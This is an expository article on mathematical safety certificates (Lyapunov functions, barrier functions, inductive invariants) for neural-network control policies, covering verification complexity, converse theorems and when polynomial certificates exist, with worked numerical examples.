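# When a Safe Learned Policy Has a Short, Checkable Certificate of Safety

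## What a safety certificate is and what the question asks

A safety certificate is a mathematical object, often a single function, that a computer can use to confirm that a controlled system will never reach a dangerous state. The idea comes from control theory, the study of how to steer systems such as robots, vehicles and power grids. Machine learning researchers adopted it when they began training neural networks to control such systems. A network may never fail even though no one has proved that it won't. Whether a proof must exist in that case, whether it can be short, and whether anyone could find it are mathematical questions whose answers depend on the kind of system.

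The oldest certificates are Lyapunov functions, which prove that a system settles at a chosen state. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) dates the theory of these functions back more than a century, though general numerical methods for constructing them appeared only in the decade before that survey. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) introduced barrier functions, which prove that a system stays out of a forbidden region. Computer scientists use a closely related certificate, the inductive invariant, to prove that a program never reaches an error.

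### Policies, closed loops and safety

A policy is a rule that maps the current state of a system to an action. The state x is a list of numbers, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and the action u might be the torque of a motor. A model of the environment, written f, gives the next state. Policy and model together form the closed loop:

x⁺ = f(x, π(x))

Here π is the policy, usually a neural network, and x⁺ is the state one step later. In continuous time, the model gives the direction and speed of motion, and the closed loop is dx/dt = f(x, π(x)). In both cases, F(x) means f(x, π(x)), and a run is the path the state follows from a given start.

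Safety is defined relative to a set of initial states and a set of unsafe states. The closed loop is safe if no run that starts in an initial state ever enters an unsafe one, however long it continues. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, separate this from the easier question of whether a policy picks a forbidden action somewhere in a given region of states. A policy can pass that check at every step and still enter an unsafe state, because small errors add up over a long run.

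The closed loop is asymptotically stable at a target state if, for any chosen distance, runs that start close enough to the target stay within that distance of it, and runs that start close enough also converge to it. The target's region of attraction is the set of starting states from which runs converge to it.

Much of the theory is about stability even where the practical concern is safety, largely for historical reasons. Prajna (2005), in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, counted stability among the "more traditional" properties and observed that control theory had built its tools for it, so they did not carry over directly to safety. A system can have one property without the other. A vehicle that circles a track forever without leaving it is safe but does not converge. A robot arm may come to rest at its target after sweeping through the place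 where someone is standing. If no run leaves a region that contains the initial states and no unsafe states, the closed loop is safe, and if every run inside that region also converges to the target, it is stable too. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, use "safe" to mean both safe and stable in this sense.

### Three kinds of certificate

A safety certificate lets us check safety using conditions on a single step, which must hold for all states in some region. Computing every run instead is impossible when there are infinitely many starting states and the runs never end.

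The inductive invariant is the simplest. It is a set S of states with three properties, which Tsukada, Unno and colleagues (2025), in *A Primal-Dual Perspective on Program Verification Algorithms (Extended Version)*, call initiation, consecution and safety:

- every initial state is in S;
- if x is in S, then F(x) is in S;
- no unsafe state is in S.

A run starts in S, and every step from S stays in S, so by induction the run never leaves S and never reaches an unsafe state. Tsukada and colleagues give the example of a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 1 at each step, with −3 as the unsafe value. The set x ≥ 0 is an inductive invariant. The set x > −2 is also one, even though it contains −1, which the counter never reaches, because an invariant need not match the reachable states exactly. The set of even numbers contains 0 and excludes −3, but it is not an inductive invariant because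 the step from 0 leads to 1.

A barrier function B expresses the same idea as an inequality. In discrete time the conditions are:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state;
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state;
- if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(F(x)) ≤ 0.

The set where B ≤ 0 is then an inductive invariant, and the same induction applies. Continuous time has no next step, so *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Rantzer, 2005) uses ∇B(x)·F(x) ≤ 0 for all x in the region under study as the last condition. B therefore never increases along a run. On a run from an initial state to an unsafe one, B would have to rise from zero or below to above zero, which the inequality rules out.

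It is tempting to ask for this inequality only on the boundary, where B = 0, and that goes wrong. Take a point that moves to the right at constant speed, dx/dt = 1, and let B(x) = x³. At x = 0 the gradient of B is zero, so the inequality holds there, yet the run from −1 passes straight through 0 and on to 1. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, work with the boundary version and therefore require a strict inequality and a nonzero gradient at every boundary point. (Their B, like that of many other authors, has the opposite sign and is positive on the safe side.)

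A Lyapunov function V behaves like an energy that the system keeps losing. With the target state at the origin, it satisfies:

- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x;
- V(F(x)) < V(x) for every x other than 0, or, in continuous time, ∇V(x)·F(x) < 0.

If the level set of all states with V(x) ≤ c is closed and bounded, and the conditions hold throughout it, then a run that starts there stays there, because V only falls. In discrete time, the run also converges to the target if V and F are continuous. If V never dropped below some positive value m, the run would stay in the band m ≤ V ≤ c. The drop V(x) − V(F(x)) has a smallest value d > 0 on that band, so V would lose at least d at every step and become negative after more than c/d steps, which is impossible. So V tends to 0, and the state tends to the target.

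*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger condition, V(F(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) with a fixed κ between 0 and 1. This also bounds the rate of decrease, since after t steps V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value. Dawson and colleagues point out that a Lyapunov function also yields barrier functions. If the initial states lie inside the level set V ≤ c and the unsafe states lie outside it, B(x) = V(x) − c is a barrier function.

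### An example with numbers

Take a plant, the engineer's word for the thing under control, that follows x⁺ = 2x + u. Left alone, with u = 0, its state doubles at each step. The policy u = −1.5x turns this into

x⁺ = 2x − 1.5x = 0.5x

and a run from 8 goes 8, 4, 2, 1. Let V(x) = x². Then V(F(x)) = (0.5x)² = 0.25x², so V falls to a quarter at each step, here from 64 to 16, 4 and 1, and κ is 0.75. The algebra holds for every x, so one line of it covers infinitely many runs of unlimited length.

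For safety, let the initial states be those from −1 to 1 and let the unsafe states be those with |x| ≥ 2. The function B(x) = x² − 1 is at most 0 on the initial states and at least 3 on the unsafe ones. If x² ≤ 1, then 0.25x² ≤ 1 too. The matching inductive invariant is the interval from −1 to 1.

A limit on the action makes the example less tame. Suppose that the motor can deliver at most 1 in either direction, so that the policy is −1.5x clipped to the range from −1 to 1. This policy is a very small ReLU network, meaning a network that combines linear maps with the function max(z, 0):

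u = 1 + max(1.5x − 1, 0) − max(1.5x + 1, 0)

The closed loop is unchanged near the origin. For x ≥ 2/3, the motor is at its limit and the closed loop is x⁺ = 2x − 1, so the distance from x = 1 doubles at each step. Runs that start between −1 and 1 still converge to 0, but runs that start above 1 or below −1 escape. The region of attraction is therefore the open interval (−1, 1), and V = x² certifies all of it.

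Everything above assumes that the plant follows the formula 2x + u. If the real plant multiplies the state by some other number a, the unclipped closed loop is x⁺ = (a − 1.5)x, and V falls only when a lies between 0.5 and 2.5. At a = 2.6 the state grows by a tenth at each step, and the certificate for a = 2, though still a correct proof about the model, does not apply to the real plant. An engineer who knows only that a lies between 1.8 and 2.2 can write that range into the model. The function x² then works as a certificate for every value in the range, since V falls to at most 0.49 of its previous value at each step. A closed loop that stays safe under some small fixed disturbance of its dynamics is called robustly safe. A certificate does not cover errors larger than the model allows for, so Cao and colleagues offer their guarantees only "under the explicitly stated assumptions".

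### What testing and training leave open

The clipped controller also shows the difference between a safe policy and one that has only passed tests. Safety is a fact about the closed loop that holds or fails whether or not anyone knows it. If the system starts at x = 1.000001, the state is about 1.001 after ten steps and above 1,000 after thirty, so a tester who stopped at ten would have seen nothing wrong. Prajna pointed out that simulation cannot cover all the behaviours of a system with a continuous state, and may miss the bad ones. Choosing tests cleverly helps to find faults, and researchers call the deliberate search for a failing run falsification. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) classes falsification with the methods that give weaker assurance than a proof, because a search that finds no failure does not rule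 one out.

It also matters how the policy was trained. Some researchers look for a certificate for a policy that is already trained. Others train the policy and the certificate together, so that training favours policies that have one. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) uses the second approach, with a term in the training loss that rewards the existence of an invariant set. After training, the computed outer bound on the states after 23 steps lay inside the bound for 22 steps, which makes the 22-step region an inductive invariant around the goal. Earlier work used a slower kind of verifier to look for the largest invariant set of a finished policy.

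Joint training can show that a task has a certifiable policy. It provides little evidence about safe policies trained without a certificate in mind, which account for most of the difficulty.

### Four questions

"Does this policy have a certificate?" can mean at least four things.

The question can mean whether any certificate exists. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) cites the standard result that a discrete-time system is safe if and only if it has a barrier function. One such function, B, is 0 on every state that some run reaches and 1 on all the others. Evaluating B requires knowing which states are reachable, so it only restates the claim. A certificate proper is a finite object from which a fixed program can confirm safety, and B may have no finite description. Existence becomes a nontrivial question when the function must meet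 further conditions, such as being smooth or falling at a certain rate. Theorems that supply such a function for every system with a given good behaviour are called converse theorems.

The question can be whether a certificate exists in a given language, the class of expressions being searched, such as polynomials of degree 4 or ReLU networks. In the example of the counter, the system is safe, but a language with only upper bounds of the form x ≤ c contains no invariant, because the counter eventually passes every bound. Tsukada and colleagues describe a subtler failure, in which the available expressions can rule out each suspected path to an error individually but cannot prove the whole system safe, so the search never ends. For Lyapunov functions, the problem is often that the level sets have the wrong shape. Those of a quadratic function are ellipsoids, as Richards and colleagues note,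 and cannot match a region of attraction of another shape.

Sometimes a theorem shows that a restricted language is enough. Alavi and colleagues proved such a theorem for monotone systems, in which raising any component of the state never lowers any component of the next state, as in some models of traffic. If raising a component of an unsafe state also always leaves it unsafe, the system is safe if and only if it has a monotone barrier function. Using neural networks built to be monotone, they certified a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and an oscillator network with 13,659.

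The question can also be whether the certificate is compact, meaning its size is at most polynomial in the size of the description of the policy and the environment. A controller with 100 bits of state has about 10³⁰ possible states. A list of the reachable ones is an inductive invariant, but it is useless if it has 10³⁰ entries. A formula like x ≥ 0 can cover as many states in three symbols. The certificate's size also includes any further evidence the checking program needs. For V = x² in the linear example, that evidence is a line of algebra, but for a neural V in several dimensions it is the computation done by a verifier, a program that tries to prove a property of a network for every input in a region or find a counterexample. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe computes guaranteed bounds on an expression over a box of states. If the bounds are too loose to determine the expression's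 sign, it splits the box in two and tries again. Dividing each of twelve axes into ten slices gives 10¹² boxes, so a short function can need a very long proof.

Finally, finding a certificate and checking it are separate tasks, and both require computation. A certificate is checkable, in the strict sense, if a fixed program can confirm it in time polynomial in the sizes of the system and the certificate. A practical verifier works under a time limit and may return "unknown". A search for candidates may also run out of budget, which Cao and colleagues record as search exhaustion. Neither result shows that no certificate exists.

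Complexity theory groups such tasks into classes by how hard they are. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof of polynomial length that a program can check in polynomial time. coNP is the class in which every "no" has such a proof. PSPACE is the class of questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Whether a ReLU policy picks a forbidden action somewhere in a box of states is a question in NP, because a state where it does so is a short proof that the answer is yes. Marzari and colleagues report that the question is also NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every question in NP. The opposite question, whether the policy avoids the forbidden action everywhere in the box, is in coNP. A single bad state proves that the policy is unsafe, but no comparably short proof is guaranteed when it is safe. Checking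 whole runs is harder still. A closed loop with n bits of state can go through as many as 2ⁿ states before it repeats one, but a program that follows it has to store only the starting state, the current state and a step count, so safety for such systems is in PSPACE. If the state can hold numbers of unlimited size or precision, no program can decide safety for every neural policy.

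## Policies that converge exponentially fast on a bounded region

Some closed loops are much easier to certify than the worst cases of complexity theory. Among the easiest are those that bring the state back to its target at a guaranteed rate. Write x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on for the states of a run, and |x| for the distance of x from the target, which again lies at the origin. The closed loop is exponentially stable on a bounded region if there are constants C ≥ 1 and α < 1 such that

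|xₜ| ≤ C αᵗ |x₀|

for every start x₀ in the region and every step t. The constant α sets the rate. C allows for overshoot, since the state may first move away from the target. In continuous time the bound is K e^(−λt) |x₀|, where K plays the part of C and λ is the rate. Every such loop has a Lyapunov function, and there is a formula for it.

### A certificate made from the runs

Add up the squared distances along the run that starts at x:

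V(x) = |x₀|² + |x₁|² + |x₂|² + …, with x₀ = x

The exponential bound keeps the sum finite, at no more than C²|x|²/(1 − α²). The sum is also at least |x|², so V is positive everywhere except at the target. The run from F(x) is the run from x without its first state, and therefore

V(F(x)) = V(x) − |x|²

So V decreases at every step, as a Lyapunov function must. In continuous time, an integral replaces the sum. In reinforcement learning terms, V is a value function: the policy's total future cost when the cost of each step is |x|².

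The integral of squared distance is finite only if runs converge fast enough. Under dx/dt = −x³, the state approaches 0 roughly as 1/√(2t), so the integral of x² is infinite, but the integral of x⁴ is x₀²/2. In 1949 José Luis Massera generalized this by replacing the square with a function of distance chosen to suit the system. Kellett (2015), in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*, credits him with the first converse theorem for asymptotic stability. In 1955 Jaroslav Kurzweil and Massera showed, almost simultaneously, that V can be infinitely differentiable even if the dynamics are only continuous. Lin, Sontag and Wang later extended the theorem to systems with disturbances and to convergence towards a bounded set instead of a single state.

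Kellett also gives a discrete-time version. If F is continuous and runs converge uniformly, there is an infinitely differentiable V that shrinks by a factor of at least e at each step. F is continuous when a ReLU policy acts on a continuous plant, so the theorem covers this case even where the policy isn't differentiable.

These results don't help an engineer much. Ahmadi and Parrilo (2013), in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations*, object that the classical theorems place V only in very broad classes of functions, which no computer can search. The explicit formula is no more practical as it stands, because computing V everywhere requires following every run forever.

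A shortened sum comes closer to being useful. Stop after N terms, and let Fᴺ(x) be the state after N steps. One step of the closed loop now removes |x|² from the sum and adds a new last term:

V(F(x)) = V(x) − |x|² + |Fᴺ(x)|²

V still decreases as long as |Fᴺ(x)| < |x|, which the exponential bound guarantees once C αᴺ < 1. With C = 10 and α = 0.9, N = 22 is enough, and the certificate is a formula containing about 22 copies of the policy and the plant. So an exponentially stable loop with moderate constants has a compact Lyapunov function, provided that the certificate language allows repeated application of F.

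Checking the certificate means proving that |F²²(x)| < |x| for every x in the region, which involves analyzing a network 22 times as deep as the policy. A verifier may succeed, but there is no guarantee that it will do so in polynomial time. To get certificates that are easier to check, researchers have looked for V in simpler classes of functions, especially polynomials.

### A policy with a kink at the target

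ReLU policies raise a difficulty for polynomials, which a small example shows. Take the plant x⁺ = 2x + u again, with the policy

u = −1.5x − 0.25·max(x, 0)

The policy pushes harder on the positive side. For x > 0 the closed loop is x⁺ = 0.25x, and for x < 0 it is x⁺ = 0.5x. No run changes sign, so the infinite sum is a geometric series on each side:

- for x > 0, V(x) = x²(1 + 1/16 + 1/256 + …) = (16/15)x²;
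- for x < 0, V(x) = x²(1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = (4/3)x².

The two pieces have the same value and slope at 0, but the second derivative jumps from 8/3 to 32/15. V is therefore not a polynomial and has no second-order Taylor expansion at the target.

The jump doesn't matter here, because the plain function (4/3)x² is also a Lyapunov function. It falls at each step by exactly x² when x is negative and by 1.25x² when x is positive. The formula produces only one of many Lyapunov functions, so a kink in that one does not show that the others have kinks.

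### Polynomial certificates for smooth systems

Suppose that V falls by at least |x|² at each step. A polynomial p that approximates V should then fall as well, provided that the approximation error is small compared with |x|². An error that is merely small everywhere is too large near the target, because the margin |x|² shrinks to zero there.

Peet (2007), in *Exponentially Stable Nonlinear Systems have Polynomial Lyapunov Functions on Bounded Regions*, achieved this by combining two standard approximations. Near the target he used the second-order Taylor polynomial m of V, whose error vanishes faster than |x|². The ratio (V − m)/|x|² is then continuous on the whole region, and Weierstrass's theorem supplies a polynomial q within any chosen distance ε of it. The polynomial

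p(x) = m(x) + q(x)|x|²

differs from V by at most ε|x|². In continuous time the decrease depends on the gradient of p, so Peet also had to match the partial derivatives of V, which took most of the work. His theorem says that an exponentially stable system on a bounded ball has a polynomial Lyapunov function there if its dynamics have n + 2 continuous derivatives, where n is the number of state variables. Polynomial dynamics meet this condition. ReLU networks don't have even one continuous derivative.

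Peet's theorem puts no limit on the degree. Peet and Papachristodoulou (2012), in *A Converse Sum of Squares Lyapunov Result with a Degree Bound*, found one for polynomial dynamics, using a shortened version of the integral. They integrated only up to the time log(2K²)/(2λ), by which the squared distance has fallen to at most half its initial value. In place of the true runs they used Picard iteration, a textbook method that starts from a crude guess at a run and improves it by repeatedly integrating the dynamics. If the dynamics are polynomials of degree q, each iteration yields a polynomial and multiplies its degree by up to q. They divided the time into N pieces and used k iterations on each, which gives a V of degree less than

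2q^(Nk − 1)

N and k depend on the rate λ, the overshoot K and the Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the velocity can differ between neighbouring states. N must exceed L·log(2K²)/λ, so the bound grows exponentially as convergence slows relative to L. The number of state variables does not appear in the bound.

For a well-behaved system the bound can be small. Peet and Papachristodoulou tested it on the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-variable system, run backwards in time so that its rest state is stable. Simulations suggested K close to 1 and λ = 0.542, which gave an estimated degree bound of 6. Their construction produced a polynomial that proved stability on a ball of radius 0.25, where the simpler function |x|² failed. But the bound grows quickly. For cubic dynamics with K = 2 and L ten times λ, it is a number of about 200 digits. This limit on the search is computable,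 but no computer could reach it. A polynomial of low degree may still exist, but the theorem can't be used to determine whether one does.

### Neural controllers

Korda (2022), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, extended the approximation argument to polynomial plants with neural policies in discrete time. He showed that if a function W has two continuous derivatives, is at least |x|², and falls by at least |x|² per step, then on any bounded region there is a polynomial Lyapunov function that satisfies the same two bounds. The proof does not use derivatives of F. If F stretches distances by at most a factor L, and a polynomial p is within ε|x|² of W, then p falls by at least (1 − ε(1 + L²))|x|² per step, which is positive for small ε.

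What remained open was whether exponential stability alone guarantees such a W. Korda wrote that he had been unable to find or prove a result of this kind. In fact it doesn't, and one dimension is enough to see why. Keep the plant x⁺ = 2x + u and use

u = −2.25x − 1.75·max(x, 0)

A positive state x goes to −2x, and a negative state x goes to −0.25x, which is positive. Starting from 1, the state goes to −2, 0.5, −1, then 0.25. The state overshoots zero at each step, but it halves every two steps, so the closed loop is exponentially stable on the whole line.

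No polynomial in x is a Lyapunov function for this loop, even on a tiny interval around 0. Close to 0, a polynomial behaves like its lowest-order term, which must be cx^m with c positive and m even for the polynomial to be positive on both sides. The step from x to −2x multiplies the polynomial's value by about 2^m, which is at least 4, so the value rises. Korda's W cannot exist either, because it must have two continuous derivatives and satisfy W ≥ |x|², so it would look like a parabola near 0 and rise on the same step. Some functions with two continuous derivatives do fall, such as x³ for positive x and |x|³/20 for negative x, but they are too flat at 0 to satisfy W ≥ |x|².

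The infinite sum gives a certificate that is hardly more complicated than a polynomial:

V(x) = (17/12)x² + (21/4)·max(x, 0)²

It is quadratic in x and in the output of one ReLU unit. The obstacle is therefore the certificate language, which can be fixed by adding the network's own units to it.

Korda's search method already does this. It describes each ReLU unit y = max(z, 0) by three polynomial conditions, y ≥ z, y ≥ 0 and y(y − z) = 0, which all hold exactly when y is the unit's output. V may be a polynomial in the state, the action and the hidden units. The Lyapunov conditions then require certain polynomials to be nonnegative wherever the ReLU conditions hold.

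Deciding whether a polynomial is ever negative is NP-hard from degree 4 upwards, as Ahmadi and Parrilo point out. The usual workaround is to impose the stronger condition that the polynomial is a sum of squares of other polynomials. A polynomial meets this condition exactly when it equals Z(x)ᵀPZ(x), where Z(x) lists all products of variables up to half the polynomial's degree and P is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Semidefinite programming, a branch of convex optimisation, can search for P and the coefficients of V at the same time. P then serves as the evidence, which a checker can verify in polynomial time by multiplying out the expression, comparing coefficients and testing the eigenvalues of P. Korda's version also uses polynomial multipliers to include the ReLU conditions.

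Korda tried the method on linear plants with 10 to 50 state variables and random ReLU networks, using only quadratic V. A network with 500 hidden units on a 10-variable plant took 59 seconds, and one with 30 layers of 20 units took 16 seconds. Larger combinations failed because setting up the problem alone took more than two hours. The solver found a certificate, up to its rounding error, for every stable loop he generated and for none of the unstable ones. Korda remarked that his theory could not explain this success, since he had also proved that no program can decide global stability for all linear plants with ReLU policies.

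The tests were probably easy. Every plant was built to be stable without a controller and then disguised by a change of coordinates, so the networks had nothing to stabilise, and they hadn't been trained for a task. The results show that the search can handle several hundred ReLU units when a quadratic certificate exists, but not how often a trained policy has one.

### The price of dimension

The size of a polynomial depends on its number of variables as well as its degree. A typical quadrotor model has 12 state variables. In 12 variables, a quadratic has 91 coefficients and a polynomial of degree 8 has 125,970. Proving that the degree-8 polynomial is a sum of squares requires a matrix P with 1,820 rows. According to Peet and Papachristodoulou, the computation needed for semidefinite programming typically grows as the sixth power of the number of rows, which here is about 4 × 10¹⁹. For a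 fixed degree, the number of coefficients still grows polynomially in the number of variables n, roughly as n⁸/40,320 for degree 8, so these certificates are formally compact but impractical to compute.

A neural network can represent V instead, but for functions in general this representation is no smaller. Grüne (2020), in *Computing Lyapunov functions using deep neural networks*, cites a theorem that the minimum number of neurons a network with one hidden layer needs to approximate every function of n variables with bounded first derivatives to within ε is on the order of (1/ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1 and n = 12, that is 10¹² neurons, ignoring constant factors.

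That count covers arbitrary functions, but Lyapunov functions of compact systems have structure that a network can use. For example, a deep enough network can compute the shortened sum by applying F repeatedly. Grüne instead used the fact that many large systems consist of small parts. He showed that if V is a sum of functions that each depend on at most d state variables, the number of neurons grows only as n^(d+1)(1/ε)^d. For 12 variables in pairs (d = 2) and ε = 0.1, this is about 170,000, again without constants. The user needs to know only an upper limit on d, and an extra linear layer can find the coordinates in which V splits into such a sum.

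When does V split up like this? It certainly does if the parts don't affect one another, since each can then have its own Lyapunov function. It also does if they affect one another weakly enough. Suppose that two parts have functions V₁ and V₂ that satisfy

dV₁/dt ≤ −V₁ + gV₂ and dV₂/dt ≤ −V₂ + gV₁

where g measures how strongly each part disturbs the other. Adding the two gives d(V₁ + V₂)/dt ≤ −(1 − g)(V₁ + V₂), so the sum falls whenever g < 1. Control theorists call conditions of this type small-gain conditions. Grüne used a nonlinear version for any number of parts and admitted that it is hard to check, because the gains and the individual functions are themselves hard to find.

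His theorem also falls short of a certificate because it bounds the error in the value of V but not in its derivative, which determines whether V decreases. An earlier version of the work, *Overcoming the curse of dimensionality for approximating Lyapunov functions* (Grüne, 2020), claims success "at least in terms of storage requirement". Grüne tested the approach by training a network on a ten-variable system made of five weakly coupled pairs, disguised by a random change of coordinates. He checked the result at random points, which provides evidence but not proof. *Separable Approximations of Optimal Value Functions and Their Representation by Neural Networks* (2025) applies a similar idea to optimal control problems in which the influence of one component on another decays exponentially with distance.

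*Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) turns such decompositions into a verification method. Each agent, such as a robot or a vehicle, has its own neural Lyapunov function and barrier function. The Lyapunov function's rate of change must stay below a weighted sum of the Lyapunov functions of the agent and its neighbours, and the weights must form a matrix that forces all of these functions to zero together. In the example of two parts, the matrix has −1 on the diagonal and g elsewhere, so the requirement is again g < 1. A similar condition on the barrier functions keeps every agent out of its unsafe set. The verifier can then check one agent at a time instead of the whole system at once. When it finds a violation, training continues on states near that point.

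Zhou and colleagues tested the method on a team of four robots avoiding obstacles and on a platoon of three automated vehicles behind a leader. Two details weaken the claim that it works at large scale. The proof allows for errors in a learned model of the dynamics, but they estimate the size of these errors from a grid of sample states, so the proof depends on the model being no worse between the grid points. They also propose reusing certificates from small systems in larger ones, but their theorem requires each agent in the new system to correspond to a different agent in the old one, which is impossible when the new system has more agents.

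### Do trained policies meet the conditions?

The theorems assume that the target is an exact rest state, but training rarely produces one. A network with nonzero biases usually outputs a slightly wrong action at the target, so the state settles nearby or keeps moving in a small neighbourhood. An engineer can easily fix this by subtracting the network's output at the target and adding the action that holds the plant still there.

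Exponential convergence is a reasonable assumption. Close to the target, a ReLU policy is linear along every ray that starts there. If the plant is linear too, halving the initial distance to the target halves the distance at every later time, so the relative rate of convergence cannot fall as the state gets closer. Every such loop that is asymptotically stable is therefore exponentially stable on any closed and bounded set inside its region of attraction. Nonlinear plants allow exceptions such as dx/dt = −x³, but only when the linear part of the dynamics is exactly on the border of stability, and a small change in the weights would normally move it off that border.

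The constants are a bigger worry, because they get worse towards the edge of the region of attraction. The clipped controller from the earlier example halves the state at each step near 0. With α = 0.5, the constant C has to be about 2.7 for starts up to 0.9 and about 23 for starts up to 0.99. No constants work for the whole region of attraction, since runs that start close enough to 1 stay near it for arbitrarily many steps. A certificate for 90% of the region may be much smaller than one for 99%.

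Kinks at the target are unlikely to matter in practice, because a kink passes exactly through the target only if the biases line up, as they do in Korda's tests, where he set every bias to zero. If no kink passes through the target and the plant is linear, the closed loop is linear near the target and the infinite sum is exactly quadratic there. Farther from the target, the margin is bounded away from zero, so smoothing V slightly does no harm. Korda's assumption then holds on any bounded region of exponential stability, and a polynomial certificate exists. Its degree may be large, particularly if a kink passes very close to the target.

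Weak coupling is plausible when each vehicle runs its own controller and reacts only to its neighbours. It is less plausible when a single network takes the whole state as input, because every action may then depend on every variable, even if the plant consists of separate parts.

Even when all the conditions hold, the engineer doesn't know C and α. Simulation can suggest values, as it did for the Van der Pol oscillator, but proving them is as hard as proving stability. The engineer therefore has to search for a certificate without knowing how large a certificate to expect. Many useful policies, such as those of walking robots, also don't converge to a point.

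## Stable systems with no polynomial certificate, or none of bounded size

Sometimes the search for a polynomial certificate fails because none exists. "Certificate" means a Lyapunov function throughout. Peet's theorem guarantees a polynomial certificate for smooth systems that converge exponentially on a bounded region. Without both of those conditions, a smooth system can converge from every starting state and still have no polynomial certificate of any degree. The examples below are closed loops, with the policy substituted in. Most run in continuous time and have two state variables, x and y.

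### Trouble far from the target

Amir Ali Ahmadi, Miroslav Krstic and Pablo Parrilo published the simplest example in 2011:

dx/dt = −x + xy

dy/dt = −y

Every run converges to the origin, and V = log(1 + x²) + y² proves it. Write s for x²/(1 + x²), which lies between 0 and 1. Then

dV/dt = −2(s − sy + y²)

The bracket is a quadratic in y with discriminant s² − 4s, which is negative unless s = 0. The bracket is therefore positive, and V decreases, everywhere except at the origin.

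No polynomial can replace the logarithm. Ahmadi's doctoral thesis, *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012), proves this by comparing a candidate's values at two points on the same run. The run that starts at (k, k) reaches (e^(k−1), 1) at time log k. For k = 10, x climbs from 10 to about 8,100 in 2.3 units of time before it starts to decay. A certificate of convergence from every start must grow without limit as the state moves away from the target. A polynomial that does so grows only like a power of k at (k, k) but exponentially in k at (e^(k−1), 1), so for large k its value has risen along the run. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (Ahmadi and El Khadir, 2018) shows that the same growth also rules out rational functions (ratios of two polynomials).

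A controller works over a bounded range, and on any such range this system has a polynomial certificate. The function x² + y² decreases along runs wherever y < 1. Runs converge exponentially on any bounded region, so by Peet's theorem a polynomial certificate also exists for larger bounded ranges.

### Trouble near the target

Other systems defeat polynomials in every neighbourhood of the target, however small. Andrea Bacciotti and Lionel Rosier found one with a parameter λ and the certificate (x² + y²)(2x² + y²)^λ. If λ is a fraction, some power of this function is a polynomial. If λ is irrational, no polynomial works, but a computer that stores λ as a fraction never meets that case. Ahmadi and El Khadir (2018), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients*, removed this loophole with a system of degree seven whose coefficients are all integers.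 Its certificate is

W = (x⁴ + y⁴)/(x² + y²)

The system moves the state around the level curves of W while pushing it inwards. The push weakens faster than the rotation as the state approaches the target, so runs near the target almost follow these closed curves. The lowest-degree terms of a polynomial certificate dominate there, so they would have to be constant on each curve and therefore equal a multiple of a power of W. No power of W is a polynomial, because setting x = √−1 and y = 1 makes the denominator zero but not the numerator.

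A system is homogeneous of degree d if multiplying the state by λ multiplies its velocity by λ^d, so runs near the target are scaled copies of runs far away. Ahmadi and El Khadir proved that every stable homogeneous system has a rational certificate, a polynomial divided by a power of |x|², where x is the state. Their proof starts from Rosier's earlier theorem that such a system has a once-differentiable certificate W that scales like |x|². The unit sphere is closed and bounded, so W and its rate of decrease both stay above some positive δ on it. A polynomial C close enough to W on the sphere, in value and in gradient, satisfies the same inequalities with δ/2 in place of δ. They then extended C to the whole space by scaling, as |x|²C(x/|x|), which introduces the denominator.

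They also showed that semidefinite programming will find such a certificate if the search goes to a high enough degree. They left open whether the denominator was ever necessary. Ahmadi and Parrilo had conjectured that every stable homogeneous polynomial system has a polynomial certificate, with no denominator.

### A cubic system that no polynomial certifies

Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, refuted the conjecture in July 2026 with this system:

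dx/dt = 4x³ − x²y − 6xy² − y³

dy/dt = x³ + 4x²y + xy² − 6y³

It is easier to understand in polar coordinates, with x = r cos θ and y = r sin θ. For any planar system with right-hand sides f₁ and f₂, dr/dt = (xf₁ + yf₂)/r and dθ/dt = (xf₂ − yf₁)/r². Here most terms cancel:

xf₁ + yf₂ = 4x⁴ − 2x²y² − 6y⁴ = r⁴(−1 + 5 cos 2θ)

xf₂ − yf₁ = (x² + y²)² = r⁴

The system is therefore

dr/dt = r³(−1 + 5 cos 2θ)

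dθ/dt = r²

The state always turns anticlockwise, and log r changes by −1 + 5 cos 2θ per radian of turning. Over a half turn the cosine averages to zero, so r shrinks by a factor of e^π, about 23. But within each half turn, r grows about 34-fold as the state crosses the horizontal axis, and a certificate has to keep decreasing during that growth.

The function

H = r² exp(−5 sin 2θ)

does so. Its logarithm is 2 log r − 5 sin 2θ, which changes at the rate

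2r²(−1 + 5 cos 2θ) − 10r² cos 2θ = −2r²

The cosines cancel, and H falls everywhere except at the origin. Since H also lies between e^(−5)r² and e⁵r², every run converges to the origin.

Now suppose that a homogeneous polynomial P is a certificate. Its degree must be even, say 2N, since an odd one would change sign between opposite points. In polar coordinates P = r^(2N)p(θ), where p is positive. Let g = p′/(2Np), which measures how fast log P varies with the angle, per degree of P. P never rises exactly when

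w = 1 − 5 cos 2θ − g

is nowhere negative. Liu and Fitzsimmons compared second Fourier coefficients. The second Fourier coefficient of a function of θ is the average of the function times e^(−2iθ) over a full turn, and it measures how much of a wave with two peaks per turn the function contains. For 5 cos 2θ it is 5/2. The wave must cancel against g and w, and neither can contain enough of it.

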